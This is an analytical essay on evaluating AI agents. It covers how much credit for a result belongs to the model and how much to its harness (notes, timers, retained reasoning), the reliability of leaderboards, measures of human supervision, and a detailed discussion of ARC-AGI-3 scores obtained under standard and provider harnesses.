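| A schedule | Background computation; initiative, if the model has to find the problem | Initiative, if a checklist names the action |
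| A fixed plan of steps | Unaided duration on that one job | Initiative in choosing sub-goals |
| Checks on answers | Unaided duration, by catching errors | Learning, if the same mistake recurs and the check catches it each time |
| Human help | None by itself | Retained state, learning, initiative and unaided duration |

The same component can appear in both columns. Suppose a timer starts the assistant every morning. If the assistant's checklist includes "pay any bill due this week", the owner has already told it what to do. If the checklist only includes "see whether anything needs attention", the model has to recognise that an unpaid bill is a problem.

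Software that checks an assistant's answers is easy to overlook because it adds nothing visible to the assistant's work. But even rare errors add up over a long job. A program that compared each payment with its invoice could correct many of these errors, and the assistant would then seem much more dependable even though the model was the same.

### Three units of evaluation

To test the bare model, the tester sends a single request without tools or stored notes and scores the answer. This test shows what the model can do when someone has put everything relevant into the prompt. It can't measure retained state or unaided duration, because the model alone has neither.

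Even a bare model has settings, such as reasoning effort. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Raising the reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. They also found that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without notice, so the tester should record the test date as well as the model's name.

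The second option is to give every model the same minimal harness, such as a simple loop with a command line and a folder for notes. This shows which model makes the best use of basic tools. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) distinguishes scaffolding that stays the same in every environment, such as a file system, from scaffolding that developers write for one kind of environment. A minimal harness should contain only the first kind.

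Using a general harness tends to lower a model's score. Kapoor and colleagues tested the same models in a general harness and in specialised ones. The models did better with the specialised harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing published research and in 11 of 12 on repairing software, though the general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24. A model's score in a minimal harness may therefore be far below what it could achieve in a better one.

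Finally, the tester can evaluate the deployed product, with its own harness and default settings, to see what a customer would get. Li and colleagues define an autonomous agent as a software system in which a language model acts as the controller, keeps persistent state, makes plans and uses tools. The product meets that definition, unlike the bare model. But a product's score goes out of date whenever the company changes the model or the harness, and it is weak evidence of how the same model would do in other software.

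Whether to test the product or the model alone depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at work, so it is natural to test the product. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools when they test long-term memory, so that test comes closer to measuring the model alone.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives a philosophical argument that supports counting stored notes as part of the system. It compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was there even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address. The notebook plays the same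 role in his life as memory does in hers, so they count it as part of his mind.

They don't extend this to every written record. When the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it. He can find things in it easily and trusts what he reads there. He also wrote the information down himself because he had accepted it as true.

An assistant's notes can meet similar conditions if the model wrote them, the harness loads them at the start of each session, and the model acts on them. Notes in an archive that the harness rarely searches don't qualify, and neither does a handbook written by a developer. Similarly, if Otto's daughter filled his notebook with instructions for every hour of the day, including when to leave for the museum and where to turn, Otto would still get there, but his daughter would have done the planning.

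In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make the main objection to the extended mind. They accuse Clark of concluding that an object is part of the thinking because it is connected to the thinker, which they call the "coupling-constitution fallacy". Someone doing a long sum may depend on a pencil, but it doesn't follow that the pencil is part of their mind. Adams and Aizawa accept that minds could extend into objects in principle, but deny that any actually do. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against the charge of fallacy and against a related objection, that its supporters have no criterion for telling cognitive processes from other processes.

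Their objection seems stronger for an AI model than for Otto. Otto continues to exist between looks at his notebook, while a model keeps nothing between requests, so it is less clear whose memory the notes would be. But a tester doesn't have to settle this. Both sides can agree on what Otto can do with and without the notebook, and a tester can measure what an AI system can do with and without its notes.

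In their survey *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view to Clark and Chalmers. They agree that external memory substantially improves retention, but they count it as a limitation that memory in current systems remains largely outside the model. Their stronger criticism is that models often fail to revise related beliefs consistently when they receive new information. That is a defect wherever the memory is stored. A tester could test for this by telling the assistant that a supplier has moved and checking whether it changes the delivery address, the expected cost and the delivery date.

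### Where the agent ends

The choice of boundary affects initiative as well as memory. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first making four choices, which together form a reference frame:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin;
- which causes to consider when deciding whether the system is the source of its actions;
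- what counts as really pursuing a goal;
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the first choice. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The third choice matters because almost anything can be described as having a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

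Suppose an assistant consists of a frozen model, a file of notes and a timer. If the system being tested is only the model, then the timer is an outside cause that starts it, and the model never changes. If the system is the whole program, it starts itself every morning and treats a supplier more cautiously after a late delivery. Both descriptions fit the same events, so people who disagree about whether the assistant has initiative, or whether it learns, may only be drawing the system's boundary in different places.

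Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but a police officer has a good reason to measure it relative to the road. Abel and colleagues mention explanatory usefulness as a possible guide to choosing a frame, but they leave the question open.

The claim being tested can guide where to draw the boundary of the system. If a company claims that its product is an AGI, the notes and timer count as part of the system, but they don't if the claim is about the model alone. The company can't fairly include the notes in the test and then credit the result to the model alone. Once it has chosen a boundary and a standard for adaptation, whether the system adapts is a question of fact.

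### Four questions about a component

Even if the whole harness counts as part of the system, some of its parts are better evidence of general ability than others. Four questions help sort them, though none is enough alone.

**Does the component carry human knowledge of the particular task?** A command line doesn't, but the prompts in CORE-Agent, one of the specialised harnesses that Kapoor and colleagues tested, give the model instructions specific to reproducing published research. In the most extreme case they found, a harness for an airline customer-service benchmark contained examples from the benchmark, so they discarded its results. Help with procedure is harder to spot than leaked examples. On ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov recovered about 34% to 60% of a specialised harness's advantage with a script that only applied a convention already in the agent's instructions.

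**Did the tested model write the software during the run?** If an assistant works out how to extract figures from invoices and saves the method as a program, the program is its own work. Pan and colleagues' optimiser used a different model to build its harness, so the harness isn't the tested model's work, even though no person wrote it. But writing something down doesn't show that the model worked it out. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research, in which an agent had come across the official answer online. An agent that copied such an answer into its notes would have written the note without solving the problem.

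**Does the software help with unseen tasks?** Rodionov changed one instruction in a general agent to encourage it to stop and report when it had difficulties. A script then reminded the agent of its goal and let it continue. Scores on a set of maze tasks rose in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 percentage points, but scores on command-line tasks changed only slightly, some up and some down.

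An agent's own experience may not transfer well either. Practicing on seven mazes lowered GPT-5.5's score on the next one, but it helped the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at one of its two reasoning settings. A component that doesn't transfer can still be useful for its original task, but it isn't evidence of general ability.

**Did the people in the comparison have equivalent aids?** Office workers have calendars, calculators and often a handbook, so a tester who compares an assistant with them should allow it a timer, tools and the same handbook, even though the handbook contains human knowledge of the task. If the people had to work from memory, a searchable log of everything that had happened would give the assistant an advantage.

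An hourly timer does well on these questions. It contains no knowledge of the task, works for any job, and gives the assistant only what an alarm clock gives a person. The model didn't write the timer, but that matters little.

### Changing the model and the harness together

To measure how much the model and the harness matter, a tester can run every model in every harness on the same tasks. Suppose two models each attempt 100 office tasks, first without stored notes and then with them. These figures are invented:

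| | Tasks completed without notes | Tasks completed with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 |
| Model B | 40 | 90 |

The best combination completes 70 more tasks than the worst. The share of this improvement that comes from the better model depends on the order of the changes. Replacing Model A with Model B adds 20 tasks (29% of the improvement) if the tester does it before adding the notes, and 60 tasks (86%) if the tester does it afterwards. The figures give no reason to prefer either order.

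This happens because the model and the notes interact. If they didn't, Model B with notes would complete 50 tasks, which is the original 20 plus 20 for the better model and 10 for the notes. The other 40 come from combining the better model with the notes, perhaps because Model B writes clearer notes or uses them at the right times.

Averaging the two orders would credit the model with 40 tasks and the notes with 30. That is a reasonable convention for dividing the credit, but it doesn't reveal a fixed contribution from either. Taking parts away from the best system doesn't reveal one either. Without the notes, the system completes 50 fewer tasks, and with Model A in place of Model B, it completes 60 fewer. These losses add up to 110, although the system completed only 90 tasks. The tester can still report that notes help Model B far more than Model A.

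Such interactions occur in real systems. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three frameworks, which are ready-made software kits for building agents, on six kinds of task. The best and worst models differed by 14.2 percentage points on average, and the best and worst frameworks by 12.4. The experimenters chose models of similar price, so comparing a cheap model with a leading one would probably show a larger gap between models.

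On travel tasks, the framework determined which of two models did better:

| | smolagents | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 71.0 |

Emde and colleagues found part of the reason in the run logs. The smolagents framework requires a tool call at every step, which led GPT-5-mini to keep asking the user for clarification. When it reached the limit of five questions, it misread the error message and repeated the same call up to 23 times. The other models did not do this in smolagents, nor did GPT-5-mini in the other frameworks. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in web browsing, where Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

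These interactions weaken many published rankings of models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 benchmarks, including the nine that Kapoor and colleagues used. They calculated reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that shows how much of the variation relevant to a ranking reflects lasting differences between the things it ranks. For models it is

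reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*t* × *h*))

*M* is the variance between models. *T* is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks better than others, and *H* is the same for harnesses. *E* is the remaining variance, *t* is the number of tasks, and *h* is the number of harnesses.

Adding tasks doesn't reduce the term for harnesses. If *M*, *T* and *H* are all 1 and *E* is 3.3 (invented values), reliability with 100 tasks and two harnesses is 0.66. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, whereas eight harnesses with the original 100 tasks would raise it to 0.88.

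On the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models inside them. The 0.148 was for Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.153. The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had results from only two or three harnesses. Even so, a leaderboard that is good evidence of which product is better can be poor evidence of which model is better.

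Using several benchmarks also helps when comparing models across many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### Removing parts and changing tasks

The grid shows whether a harness matters, but not which part of it does. To find out, the tester can remove one component, run the tasks again, and restore that component before removing the next. With eight components, this requires nine versions of the system, including the complete one.

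This method misses components that can replace each other. Suppose an assistant can find last week's instructions either in its notes or by searching old conversations. Removing one source might change nothing, but removing both would leave it unable to find the instructions. Testing every pair of removals takes another 28 versions. Testing every combination of the eight components takes 256, which is rarely practical, so the tester should choose pairs of components that seem likely to do the same job.

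The tester should also record how much computation the system uses. Rodionov's instruction to stop and report made the agent use more tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the improvement came from a better procedure or from more thinking. Repeating the comparison with equal token budgets would help. Systems with similar results can also differ widely in cost. Kapoor and colleagues spent $171 running GPT-5 in SeeAct on Online Mind2Web and $1,577 running Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse, but the difference in accuracy was only two percentage points.

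The final tasks should be new to both the model and the harness's developers. Ideally, someone writes them after the developers have finished. If a specialised harness adds 20 points on the old tasks but only 5 on new tasks of the same kind, most of its advantage depended on details of the old tasks. The tester can then try tasks of a different kind to see whether the 5-point gain remains.

### Counting human help

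People who supervise an agent also contribute to its results, and counting how often they step in measures only part of that contribution. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude's median turn, the time it worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted, was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

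These figures describe how people used the agent and don't show how long it could have worked. Most users gave it short jobs, and the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust and improvements to the product partly explain the growth. The figures also aren't comparable with METR's time horizon, which isn't based on running time.

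Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests the agent needed less help. But a raw count doesn't distinguish a simple "yes, go on" from a correction that saves the project.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A tester would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group supervised the agent more, depending on whether they counted approvals or interruptions.

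The people in these sessions also did much of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A single prompt led to about ten actions by the agent.

In comparisons of similar work, Claude could verify from the record that 15% of novices' sessions ended in success, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with people who had at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. Claude also judged the users' expertise from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. But if the difference is real, the same product will get different scores depending on who supervises it.

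A tester should record what each intervention contained as well as how many there were. Permission to send a letter adds little to an assistant's ability, but advice about which letter to send may add a great deal. The tester can repeat the test with a supervisor who can only approve or refuse actions. If the assistant's success rate falls from 80% to 30%, the first supervisor was supplying much of the judgement that the tester had credited to the assistant.

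## The ARC-AGI-3 scores with and without retained reasoning

Systems play the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without a supervisor's help, so a score depends only on the model and its harness. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Neither harness contained any knowledge of the games, and they differed mainly in what the model could keep from one move to the next.

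### Games without instructions

ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the 135 games. It has published 25, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Players get no explanation of what the controls do, what the shapes are or how to win. In the public game ls20, for example, they have to discover that they are carrying a symbol, that certain markers rotate or recolour it, and that they must make it match a target and take it there before their energy runs out. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

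The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) says that its games test exploring, modelling how the game works, setting goals, and planning. It describes goal-setting as a cornerstone of autonomy that draws on an agent's "own intrinsic drive". But every model receives an instruction that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model only has to work out what counts as winning, so the games test whether it can infer an unstated goal, not whether it has final goals of its own.

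The games are turn-based, so nothing on the grid changes until the player acts. ARC Prize wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a player can think for an hour before a move without penalty. The learning is also brief compared with that in a month-long office job. The median attempt by a human tester lasted 7.4 minutes.

### How the scoring works

For each level that an AI completes, the core of the rule is

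level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the formula gives a score of (10/100)² = 1%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, because the ratio is squared. In the official tests, ARC Prize stops the AI once it has used five times the baseline, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is about 4%.

An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the last has six times the weight of the first and makes up 6/21, or 29%, of the game's score. The total score is the average across all games. A total of 25% could mean that an AI completed every level with twice as many actions as the baseline, or that it played a quarter of the games perfectly and completed no levels in the rest.

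ARC Prize changed two parts of the rule on April 14, 2026. The baseline for each level had been the second-best human tester, and it became the median of the testers who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, a single lucky choice early on could decide who came near the top. The other change raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, though a whole game still can't score more than 100%. (The formula printed in the technical report would allow 132% for a level, because it applies the limit before squaring, but the text gives 115%.)

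Suppose an AI reaches the 115% maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game and takes 25% more actions than the baseline on the last, which earns 64%. Its score for the game is now 100%, but would have been 90% under the old maximum. ARC Prize put the overall effect of both changes at about half a percentage point. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) listed no further change to the rule by late November, so changes in scoring can't explain the differences among the results from July onwards.

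Most people score well below 100%. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. In ARC Prize's data on the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve every game means that at least two people finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

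### Scores below 1%

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on the semi-private games: 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20.

A different harness could change the scores dramatically on some games. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, and then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. One from Duke University let the model run code to search and process the record of its past moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses do well on games their designers have seen and don't transfer to others. The Decoder, a technology news site, likewise described tr87 as a known game and bp35 as an unfamiliar one.

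The example is weak evidence for that conclusion. According to the technical report, the researchers had ls20, ft09 and vc33 to work with, but not tr87, so the harness may have succeeded on a game its builders had never seen. People also find bp35 hard, and two of 14 finished it, compared with six of 12 for tr87. The 97.1% score does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls well enough to play efficiently, so its zero in the standard test had another cause.

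ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks for the cause of the low scores in the models. It draws on a staff review of 160 recordings of these two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what a single action did without working out the general rule. They mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and they completed levels without learning anything they could use on the next. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into matching places, and it never recovered from the misunderstanding.

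These were real mistakes, but any player that forgot its reasoning after every move might make them. The recordings alone couldn't show whether the model or the harness's limits on its memory caused them.

### What the official harness discarded

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, the highest score at the time. The low score puzzled its developers, since Sol had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. They examined its attempts and found two problems with the harness.

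Models like Sol write private reasoning before each reply, where they may work out what a shape does, what to try next and why. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every move and kept only the moves, the frames and some brief notes. Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move, from a record that left out its earlier reasoning.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew beyond 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 frames. Some levels take longer than that, such as the sixth level of vc33, where the human baseline is about 50 actions.

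OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One retains the model's private reasoning across moves, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the whole game.

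OpenAI's explanation is plausible and the drop in tokens supports it, though the company had an obvious interest in a higher score. OpenAI reports that retained reasoning made Sol's strategies more coherent and that compaction then improved the score further. But it published a score only for both settings together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

The 38.3% is also hard to compare with other models' scores. The Decoder's headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just achieved, but Opus 5 had played the semi-private games in the official harness. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones for both people and AI, while its later testing policy describes them as harder. Sol did better on the public games, scoring 13.3% against 7.8% on the semi-private games in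 the same harness. There is no reliable way to convert scores between the two sets, so only scores on the same set should be compared.

### Writing a program of the game

Some teams went further and gave models a place to build up an explicit theory of each game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness that has the model write its theory as a program. Given a frame and an action, the program predicts the next frame. The system works in a cycle:

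1. The model writes the program or revises it.
2. The harness runs every recorded move through the program and reports each wrong prediction.
3. The model searches inside the program for a series of moves that would reach its target. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

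Zeng and colleagues tried this on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and two reasoning settings of GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% in the official harness and from 86.1% to 99.2% in Schema. Fable 5 did best, finishing all 25 games with 57% as many actions as the human baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier announcement, gave similar figures, but the team had raised those scores by replaying low-scoring games with a second model or a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result.

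Much of the improvement didn't require Schema. The same models scored 45.4% to 62.3% in Claude Code and Codex, ordinary coding harnesses that let them keep files and run code. To see what Schema's parts added, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten longest games:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
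| No tools for searching ahead | 59.2% |
| Theory in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

In ls20, the version that didn't stop at wrong predictions assumed that it could reuse a refuelling station. It carried on for 42 actions after the game contradicted its theory, then returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

A strong enough model can do without most of this. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared versions of a Codex agent that differed in how they had to record their theory of a game. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, a version that only had to keep a written description, but could still write small scripts, completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A version that also had to maintain a program and check it against past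 frames scored higher, at about 99%, and also completed every level at a lower effort setting.

These results show that models given files and code could play the public games very well by mid-2026, but not that they could play unseen games as well. Rodionov notes that Sol came out after the public games, and treats the result as evidence about the public set only. There is some evidence that Schema helps elsewhere. On 21 text games from another benchmark, DiG-bench, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 with Schema and 11 without it.

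### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize had decided to test models in two ways. In its Standard harness, the model sees the game through a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and carries forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context. For Astra, this meant keeping its private reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. Astra played the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort (costs are to the nearest $100):

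| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the adapter added between 36 points (at max) and 80 points (at low). With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference to the score, although scores so close to the ceiling may hide differences that harder games would reveal. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences between the adapter scores mean little.

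The six adapter runs scored better and cost about $118,000 in total, compared with about $240,000 for the six standard runs. ARC Prize also compared the 167 combinations of game and effort setting, including public games, that Astra solved in both harnesses. On these, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. At max effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

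TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played in the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both in the standard harness. That is still a huge improvement, so TNW's headline is too simple. Retained reasoning helps most when the reasoning is good, and Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI gave it the same two kinds of help.

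### Why no reasoning beat a little reasoning

In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 17.5% with reasoning set to low. One would expect the opposite, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference in its report.

The most likely explanation is that the harness saves the model's replies but not its private reasoning. The instructions in the technical report tell the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. With private reasoning turned off, any thinking the model does has to go in its reply, so the harness keeps it. At the low setting, the model can do some of that thinking privately, and the harness then discards it. Low effort may therefore lead to both brief reasoning and poor notes. At higher settings, Astra may reason well enough to make up for the loss, or write better notes.

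The costs fit this explanation. The run without reasoning cost the most, as expected if Astra wrote long replies and had to reread them every turn, though extra moves would also have raised the cost. With the adapter, which retains private reasoning, low reasoning effort did slightly better than no reasoning.

Chance is a less likely explanation. If luck typically moved the score for a single game by 30 points, it would move the average over 55 games by about 4 points and the difference between two runs by about 6. The actual difference was 17.7 points. A tester could find out which explanation is right by comparing the length of Astra's replies at the two settings, or by repeating the low-effort run and telling Astra to write all its reasoning in the reply.

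### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize says it uses one minimal harness mainly to measure the AI's general intelligence, rather than the human intelligence that went into building software for the benchmark, and to let people compare companies' models on equal terms. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in this standard harness, which supplies all the necessary information and leaves the model to decide what to write down.

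OpenAI replies that a benchmark never measures a model in isolation. Sol was trained to use its earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex keep that reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests the model under conditions users rarely encounter. OpenAI recommends relying on tests with the same settings as its products.

OpenAI is right that the official harness was not neutral, because deleting reasoning is a design choice with large effects. ARC Prize's objection to specialised harnesses doesn't apply to settings that contain nothing about the games. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this in his response to OpenAI, ruling out software made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that every customer can use. The human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, though they had no notepad or programming tools. Retained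 reasoning gives a model roughly what those people had, while a coding harness gives it considerably more.

ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the standard harness. Companies manage context in different ways, which Chollet called "a potential parity issue", and outsiders can't read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves. The standard harness also separates the best models more clearly now that adapter scores are near the ceiling. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the foundation released on December 4:

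| Model | Standard | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon differ by 2.5 points with their companies' adapters and by 20.5 points without them. A customer choosing a product might reasonably ignore the larger gap, but it matters for judging which model keeps better notes for itself.

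ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels the harness, which is better than choosing one score because a single number had led people to compare results from different tests. The technical report had also predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into the services they sell, as happened when step-by-step prompting became part of reasoning models. Retained reasoning and compaction are further examples, and they make it harder to say where the model ends and the harness begins. Both do well on the criteria for crediting a harness's parts because they contain no knowledge of the task and work for almost any long job.

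### What the gain came from

Background computation does not explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. The games pause between moves, and both harnesses call the model only when a move is due. Compaction does need computation that produces no move, but the harness runs it mid-game because the context is full, so it is part of the task. The adapter also didn't help by making Astra think more, since Astra used fewer tokens with it on the games that both harnesses solved. A system that computes only on request matched or beat the human baseline on nearly every level once it could keep its reasoning.

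The gain must therefore come from the state that the harness retained and the way it handled context. But Astra also had some memory in the standard harness, where it could carry notes forward, and its notes were very good. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps of unfinished plans. A single line could specify which mechanism to extend, which to retract and in what order. The two scores therefore compare these notes with a fuller record, and a system with no retained state would probably have scored much lower than 62.7%.

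Practice on similar puzzles may also have raised the scores of recent models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Such practice might explain part of the rise from one model to the next, but it does not explain well why the same model scores differently on the same games under two harnesses, unless the practice taught the model to depend on retained reasoning.

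ARC Prize's comparison doesn't show which setting matters more, because the adapter changed both at once, as OpenAI's experiment had. To separate their effects, a tester would also have to run the model with each setting changed on its own.

A small entry in ARC Prize's competition suggests that an agent can perform well even if it loses old messages. The Duck, by the research group Tufa Labs, won a mid-competition prize in July with a 27-billion-parameter model (ARC Prize, 2026). It continuously drops its oldest messages so that it can play indefinitely, but it also stores the game state as variables in a running Python session. Losing old messages presumably does less damage when the important information is stored elsewhere.
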